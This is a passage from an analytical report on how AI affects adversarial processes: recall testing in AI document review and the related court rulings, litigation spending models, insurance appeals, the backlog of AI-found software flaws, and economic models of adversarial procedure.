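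### Recall and the elusion test

*Recall* is the share of all relevant documents that a review finds. To calculate it, the lawyers need to know how many relevant documents they missed, but they can't read every discarded document, so in an *elusion test* they read a random sample of them. The *elusion rate* is the share of discarded documents that are relevant.

Suppose a review finds 4,000 relevant documents and discards 100,000 others. Reviewers read 1,500 of the discarded documents and find that 15, or 1%, are relevant. The review therefore missed about 1% of 100,000, or 1,000 documents, and its recall is 4,000 out of 5,000, or 80%. In general, if the review finds F relevant documents and discards D with an elusion rate of e,

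recall = F / (F + eD)

With 15 relevant documents in a sample of 1,500, the 95% confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 560 to 1,640, so recall could be anywhere from 71% to 88%. If the reviewers had found none, the rule of three would put the number missed below about 200 and recall above 95%.

A low elusion rate doesn't guarantee high recall, because recall also depends on how many relevant documents the review found. The figures in the table are all based on 100,000 discarded documents.

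| Relevant documents found | Elusion rate | Relevant documents missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 80% |
| 500 | 1% | 1,000 | 33% |
| 4,000 | 3% | 3,000 | 57% |
| 30,000 | 3% | 3,000 | 91% |

The test can also miss whole groups of documents. If search terms removed another 1,000 relevant documents before the software reviewed them, a sample of the documents the software rejected won't include any of them. True recall in the first row would then be 67%, not 80%.

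The definition of relevance causes a similar problem. Suppose the company's files contain 3,000 contracts of a kind that its lawyers wrongly treat as irrelevant. Software that follows the lawyers' decisions will discard these contracts, and the same lawyers will mark them irrelevant again when they check the sample. The test still gives a recall of 80%, but the true recall is 50%. The other side therefore has good reason to examine the lawyers' decisions as well as the software.

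A recall of 80% is less alarming when compared with human performance. In a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron, lawyers and paralegals ran keyword searches on about 40,000 documents from a lawsuit. They believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but had found about 20%. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack (2011) compared software-assisted review with manual review on five search tasks. Average recall was 77% with software and 59% for manual review. About 85% of the documents selected with software were relevant, compared with 32% for manual review.

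The software results came from especially successful teams, so an ordinary firm might not match them. Both studies also predate language models, so they can't show how well a tool like aiR performs. But they show that a company that replaces software with human readers shouldn't expect to find everything.

### Two rulings in one week

A party must make a reasonable search for relevant documents, one that a careful lawyer could defend given the stakes of the case and the work involved. It doesn't have to find every one. Under Rule 26(g), a lawyer must sign a certificate that a reasonable inquiry supports the response, but ComplexDiscovery notes that the rule has never required lawyers to read every document. When a model does most of the reading, the inquiry consists mainly of writing the prompt, checking samples and keeping records of the results.

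*Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust suit by LinkedIn subscribers, tested this standard on a language model. LinkedIn used 25 search strings to select 204,444 documents, and the model, aiR, then made the final decision on whether each was relevant. People checked samples from each category. The plaintiffs asked the court to stop LinkedIn from filtering with search strings and to make it run aiR on all the files of 19 employees. They also asked the court to make LinkedIn disclose its elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of human checkers.

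Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all three requests on June 30, 2026. The plaintiffs hadn't shown that the search strings were too narrow, and files from just two of the employees came to about 800 gigabytes. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her explanation that courts disfavour "discovery on discovery", an inquiry into how the other side searched. A party seeking one must identify a specific deficiency in what it received, and the plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents under review. She still ordered both sides to discuss the search strings.

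New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) emphasises that Beeler applied the usual tests of reasonableness and proportionality, not a stricter one for AI. DLA Piper (2026), Peck's current firm, calls *Schulte* the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on relevance. "Accept" is a little strong, because the plaintiffs never challenged that use and Beeler didn't have to rule on it. The order also doesn't bind other courts.

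Two days later, another magistrate judge in the same district, Thomas Hixson, gave a party more access. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was suing Uber, which was using traditional TAR with a recall target of 75%. Uber's reviewers were marking only about 10% of documents as relevant. The FTC thought their standard was too narrow, while Uber said the rate was low because its search terms were broad. The FTC asked Hixson to raise the target to 85% and to let it see some of the training documents that reviewers had marked irrelevant.

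eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports that Hixson refused to change the recall target because Uber's deadline was 11 days away. He didn't rule that 75% was good enough. The difference could be large. Uber expected to produce around 156,000 documents, and if these were 75% of the relevant ones, another 52,000 would be missing. A recall of 85% would recover about 21,000 of those.

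Hixson did order Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 documents that its reviewers had marked irrelevant in the first training set. Uber had argued that these decisions would reveal its lawyers' thinking. Hixson replied that, by that logic, so would decisions to mark documents relevant, and no party would ever hand over documents after a review.

A sample of 300 is large enough to be useful. If the FTC found no mistakes in it, the rule of three would put the share of rejected documents that were wrongly rejected below about 1%. Even 1% matters, though, because only a tenth of the documents were marked relevant. At that rate, reviewers of 1,000 documents would mark 100 as relevant and wrongly reject nine of the other 900, missing about 8% of the relevant documents.

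*Schulte* and the Uber case are hard to distinguish by the strength of the complaints, since both the plaintiffs and the FTC relied partly on numbers that looked too small. But the FTC had a more specific theory, that reviewers were training the software badly, which a small sample could test. Berman and colleagues also stress that LinkedIn had satisfied an existing disclosure agreement. They report that courts have long disagreed about how much a party must reveal about its software when there is no such agreement.

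Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal was more cautious about language models. In *Gormsen v. Meta Platforms* in December 2025, it declined either to require or to forbid AI-assisted review. According to ComplexDiscovery, the tribunal considered the technology generally appropriate for supplementing human review, with rigorous checks, but questioned whether language models could handle a case that complex. LinkedIn's use of aiR went beyond supplementing human review, since the model made the final decisions.

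### Why the bars differ

The burden of proof differs between expert evidence and document review. A party that offers an expert's AI-based opinion at trial has to show that the method is reliable before the jury hears the opinion. In *Schulte*, a document review case, LinkedIn only had to describe its method, and the plaintiffs had to show a problem with the result. If neither side has good evidence about a system's accuracy, its output should be inadmissible under Rule 702, but a document review that uses the system can go ahead.

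The committee's working draft on deepfakes divides the burden. A party that calls a recording a deepfake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The side offering it would then have to show that the recording is more likely than not authentic. Without the first step, a bare accusation could force an opponent to defend every recording it has. Such challenges are rare in federal courts so far, and only 15 of the 931 judges who answered a survey had encountered one.

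Judges also consider whether the other side can test the method. Cross-examination helps justify admitting imperfect experts, and its absence is the main worry about Rule 707. In document review, the requesting side is usually less able to test the method. It sees the documents it receives but not the discarded ones, so it can't measure elusion itself. To get the measurements under *Schulte*, it must first find a specific gap by other means, such as an email that refers to an attachment nobody produced.

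A better reason for the lower standard is that mistakes in document review can be repaired. If a missing document comes to light before trial, the company can hand it over, and the judge can order a new search. If the company mistakenly hands over a confidential exchange with its lawyers, the court can let it take the document back. But a jury that has relied on a false match can't easily undo its verdict, and a court may refuse to let a party replace a faulty expert declaration, as the judge did in *Kohls*.

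Errors in document review can be repaired only if someone finds them, and the side using the AI may benefit from its mistakes. A law firm wants fake citations caught before it files them, but a company whose software misses a damaging email may win the case because of it. The requesting side needs the error found but may have almost no chance of detecting it. Lawyers risk punishment if they certify a search they know is inadequate, but that does little about errors they haven't noticed.

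Parties can agree on rules that make AI review easier to test. In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, another case in the same district, they negotiated such rules, and the court adopted them on July 7, 2026. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) lists the terms. Each side must identify its AI models, disclose its prompts, and report any change to a prompt within three business days. It must also sample the documents that the AI discards, with 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points, a sample of about 2,400 documents by the usual formula. The parties expect the elusion rate, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, not to exceed 3%.

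These terms give each side much more than the *Schulte* plaintiffs got. But a review that finds 4,000 relevant documents and discards 100,000 has a recall of only 57% at a 3% elusion rate. A party negotiating such an agreement should also ask for a minimum recall and a sample of the documents that the search terms removed.

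## What happens when both sides use AI

AI makes it cheaper to write a brief, a denial letter or a program, and to find errors in one. A law firm that runs a citation checker before filing a brief can remove the errors its opponent would have found with the same checker. The opponent then needs a better tool or a person to find the rest. But a filed brief stays on the record for years, so the opponent can search it again with newer models, which may catch errors that today's checkers miss.

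Whoever finds an error also has to be able to act on it. A lawyer can delete a bad citation in a minute, but a program's maintainers have to write a fix, test it and get users to install it, and a patient who spots a mistake in an insurance denial has to appeal and wait. If AI reduces the work of finding errors faster than the work of correcting them, many of the errors people find will stay uncorrected.

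### More work for the same result

*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) distinguishes a lawyer's outputs, such as briefs and motions, from the outcome the client wants, such as a settled dispute. The outcome often depends on whether one side's lawyers do better than the other's. If both sides produce more and better work, neither gains an advantage, and each may need the extra work just to keep its original chances.

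A simple contest model of a kind economists often use shows how this could happen. Two sides are fighting over an amount V. If one files x pages of useful work and the other files y, the first wins with probability x/(x + y). At a cost of c per page, it chooses x to maximise

Vx/(x + y) − cx

The best choice satisfies Vy/(x + y)² = c. If both sides have the same costs, each files V/(4c) pages and spends V/4, whatever a page costs. The table applies this to a $100,000 dispute in which AI cuts the cost of a page from $100 to $10.

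| Who has AI | Pages filed by A and B | Each side spends | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 250, 250 | $25,000 | 50% |
| Only A | 826, 83 | $8,300 | 91% |
| Both | 2,500, 2,500 | $25,000 | 50% |
| Both, with a 250-page limit | 250, 250 | $2,500 | 50% |

When only A has AI, B largely gives up, so both spend less. When B gets AI too, both return to their old spending and their old chances of winning, and the judge has 5,000 pages to read instead of 500. The model ignores the merits of the case and assumes that more work always helps. If a page limit makes that second assumption false, both sides save money. Curl and colleagues allow for this, since courts often limit the length of filings and some legal questions are simple enough that extra work stops helping.

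Curl and colleagues' main historical evidence is discovery in lawsuits, where each side can make the other spend money. One side can request far more than it needs, and the other can hide the useful documents among thousands of useless ones. Digital search made it cheaper to review a document, but companies also began to keep many more documents. They cite a survey of Fortune 200 companies in which average litigation costs in large cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. A trade association of defence lawyers estimated that parties produced over a thousand pages in discovery for every page they showed at trial.

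This evidence is fairly weak, and Curl and colleagues admit it is too limited to show what digitisation caused. US consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2000 and 2008, so the real increase in costs may have been closer to 40% than to the 74% in the raw figures. Nobody knows what the same lawsuits would have cost with paper records. The argument also doesn't apply to work without an opponent, such as estate planning, and it applies less to contracts, where both sides can gain from a better agreement.

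### People who had no lawyer

In *Law's Cost Disease*, Abramowicz is more hopeful about what would happen if AI made lawyers much more productive. More people could afford to enforce their rights, and defendants with strong cases would be less willing to pay to settle weak claims. Suppose defending against a baseless claim would cost a company $40,000, so it settles for $30,000. If AI cuts the cost of the defence to $4,000, the company has no reason to settle for more.

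Abramowicz also expects more trials. If a trial in the earlier $100,000 dispute added $3,000 to the two sides' costs instead of $30,000, they would go to trial when their estimates of the plaintiff's chances differed by three percentage points rather than 30.

Curl and Abramowicz disagree mainly about whether the amount of work will grow as fast as its price falls. It probably won't in small, simple cases. According to Curl and colleagues, more than 70% of defendants in US debt-collection suits lose by default because they never respond, even though many of the suits have no merit and responding isn't complicated. A defendant who files nothing can't win, so filing one page helps her far more than filing a thousandth page helps a corporation. Once she has proved that she paid the debt, the collector gains little by filing another hundred pages.

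The law may keep her from getting that help. Most of the US restricts legal advice from non-lawyers, and it's unclear whether these rules cover AI tools. New York has a tick-box form for debt cases, but it asks whether the defendant wants to invoke "laches", a defence based on the other side's unreasonable delay. When the nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form, it had to sue for permission. It won an injunction but lost it on appeal.

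Debt collectors filed about 1.7 million suits in 1993 and about 4 million in 2013, as it became easier to buy old debts and sue over them. An AI tool that helped defendants answer these suits would make the weakest ones less profitable, but the same technology could help collectors file more of them.

### Appeals written with AI

Health insurance has the same imbalance, because an insurer handles thousands of denials while a patient may contest one in her life. In *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials*, Semuels (2026) reports that insurers use AI to deny care and that patients can use it to appeal. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, Tahir (2026) describes a government trial that uses AI to decide whether to approve several Medicare services in advance. Officials say such reviews can reduce fraud and costs, but doctors and patients have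 called the trial "horrendous".

Help with an appeal can now be very cheap. GetMyYes' *Health Insurance Appeal Help, Step by Step* offers a plain-English summary of a denial letter for free and a packet of appeal documents for $5. Unell (2026), in *AI Denials & AI Appeals*, explains that if a California regulator has overturned an insurer's demand for an X-ray before an MRI scan, a language model could reuse the regulator's wording in a new appeal. A patient would be unlikely to find that ruling herself.

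Unell also cites a survey in which 21% of privately insured adults said they or a relative had been denied coverage in the past year, and about half of those had appealed. That rate isn't comparable to the 11.5% appeal rate for Medicare Advantage denials, because the survey rate is based on people who remembered a denial, while the Medicare rate is based on every denied request.

No published study appears to have measured how AI-written appeals affect appeal or reversal rates. *Half of Denials Get Reversed* (Potter, 2026) gives a baseline from a Bloomberg analysis of 2025 data from five large insurers. Patients won about half of their appeals, and as many as nine in ten in some plans.

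AI appeals could get more patients treated even if the share of appeals that succeed fell. Suppose patients appeal 100 of 1,000 denials and win 70. If cheap AI tools raise the number of appeals to 400 and patients win 200, the success rate drops from 70% to 50%, but nearly three times as many patients get their treatment.

More appeals may not make insurers more careful. Suppose an insurer saves $300 each time it refuses a valid request and the patient accepts the refusal. Patients who appeal always win, and the insurer then pays the $300 plus $100 to handle the appeal. Careless refusals stay profitable until 75% of patients appeal. If the insurer uses AI to cut the handling cost to $10, that threshold rises to 97%. Penalizing each wrong denial would lower the threshold much more effectively than making appeals cheaper could raise the appeal rate.

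### Finding software flaws and fixing them

Computer security has the best data on what happens when searching for errors takes less effort. Researchers record software vulnerabilities in a public catalogue as CVEs. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by November 13. Another tracker had 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds other causes, including organisations clearing backlogs and researchers examining software that nobody had looked at closely before.

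Attackers have exploited about 1.4% of the 2026 vulnerabilities, or 1,363. VulnCheck says that share has stayed steady, but the total has doubled, so about twice as many flaws have been exploited. The share may still rise, because attackers have had little time to use the most recent flaws. Google's researchers use a much smaller count, which is also rising, from 127 exploited vulnerabilities in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

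Much of the danger comes after a flaw becomes public. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after a patch, work out what the patch fixed, and attack users who haven't installed it. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in open-source software shows how far repair can lag behind discovery. The table gives Anthropic's (2026) figures for November 2.

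| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms judged it valid | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or the firms reported it to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers released a patch | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reported flaws directly to maintainers, without the firms' check. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives a lower count of repairs from VulnCheck, which found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that maintainers had received. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are part of the 629, which also include patches that the ledger doesn't yet mark as fixed. Maintainers have patched about 12% of the reported flaws if all 629 are counted, or 4% if only the 217 are.

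The share of reported flaws that maintainers have patched is rising, but so is the number left unpatched. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that as of May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%. Over the next five months, they received about 21 new reports a day and patched about three a day, so the number of reported but unpatched flaws tripled from about 1,500 to 4,500.

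Part of the delay comes from reports that turn out to be wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, assessed reports from Anthropic's automated scanner. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that of 34 published reports, the curl project rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. Although curl is only one heavily studied program and VulnCheck sells vulnerability data of its own, these results contrast sharply with the 94% of findings that the outside firms judged valid. As with long briefs, AI has made the reports easy to produce, but a person still has to read them.

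The longer a flaw goes unrepaired, the more likely it is that someone else will also find it. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, although some may be the same model reporting one flaw twice. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that models increasingly rediscover each other's findings, so from January 2027 the company will normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90.

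If another searcher has a 10% chance of finding a flaw each month, the chance is 27% over three months. But publishing an unpatched flaw reveals it to every attacker, so shortening the disclosure deadline from three months to one helps only if it gets patches out sooner. Anthropic plans to send a patch with its reports where it can, and to allow more time for software that is hard to update.

Organisations that search their own code can act much faster. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). APNIC notes that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, can find and resolve hundreds in a single release. These issues may be less serious than those in the ledger. But the people who received the reports also controlled the code and had paid staff to fix it,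 and many open-source projects have no such staff.

### Whether opposition makes decisions more accurate

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, found that a decision-maker learns more from two opposing parties than from one neutral investigator, even if the investigator is as well informed as the parties are on average. This is because the decision-maker can put the burden of proof on the side that should find it easier to meet, and then learn from that side's silence.

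Suppose a tribunal must decide whether a patient qualifies for treatment, and half of such patients do. If she qualifies, she can find a record that proves it 80% of the time. If she doesn't, the insurer can prove she doesn't only 20% of the time. When neither side has proof, she probably doesn't qualify, so the tribunal should rule against her. It will be wrong in 10% of all cases, when a patient qualifies but can't find a record to prove it. A neutral investigator who finds proof half the time, whether or not the patient qualifies, has to guess in the other half and gets 25% of all cases wrong.

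The advantage disappears if the burden of proof is on the wrong side. If the tribunal ruled for the patient whenever neither side had proof, it would be wrong in 40% of cases. By this logic, the court in *Schulte* put the burden on the wrong side, because only LinkedIn could measure what its software had missed.

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a different reason for using opponents, based on effort. Suppose an investigator gets a bonus only if her evidence changes a decision. Once she has found a good argument for one side, finding an equally good one for the other would cancel it out and lose her the bonus, so she stops looking. Two advocates who are each paid for winning will both keep looking. *Partisan Advocates* finds that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones, even when pay can depend on the information they provide. AI may weaken the argument about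 effort, because an investigator who can search both sides for a few dollars needs less of an incentive to do it, though she could still hide what she finds.

Other models are less favourable to opposition. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) assumes that each party shows the court only its most favourable evidence, while a neutral investigator reports the average. It finds that neither system is always better.

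Suppose experts' estimates of an injury's cost average $100,000, with a standard deviation of $20,000. If each side consults five experts and shows the court only the figure that most helps its case, the court sees about $123,000 and $77,000, and the midpoint is right. If the plaintiff uses AI to run 100 analyses while the defendant still relies on five experts, the plaintiff's figure rises to about $150,000 and the midpoint to $113,000. If both sides run 100 analyses, the midpoint is right again, but the two figures are about $100,000 apart.

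These arguments work best when the parties can hide evidence but not invent it. In *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, Emons and Fluet let the parties distort evidence at a cost and find that the two never both testify. A party testifies when the evidence strongly favours it, and otherwise neither does. AI makes it cheaper both to distort evidence and to check it, so its effect on accuracy depends partly on whether the other side can afford to check.

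Opposition is least reliable when one side is much weaker. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds that an adversarial system achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. But a neutral system may still be better, because the state can choose how much to spend on investigation, while each party to an adversarial case is limited by its own wealth. In the tribunal example, if the patient is too ill or poor to search properly and finds her record only 10% of the time, her silence is very weak evidence against her. A tribunal that still rules against her when she has no proof will be wrong in 45% of cases.

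An AI tool that found the record for her would improve her chances and make the decision more accurate. But lower prices alone may not help a weaker party if the stronger one can always do more. Suppose one side of the $100,000 contest can spend only $1,000. At $100 a page, it files ten pages, its opponent's best response is to file 90, and the weaker side wins 10% of the time. At $10 a page, the two sides file 100 and 900 pages, and the weaker side still wins 10% of the time. A 250-page limit at that lower price would raise its chance to 29%.
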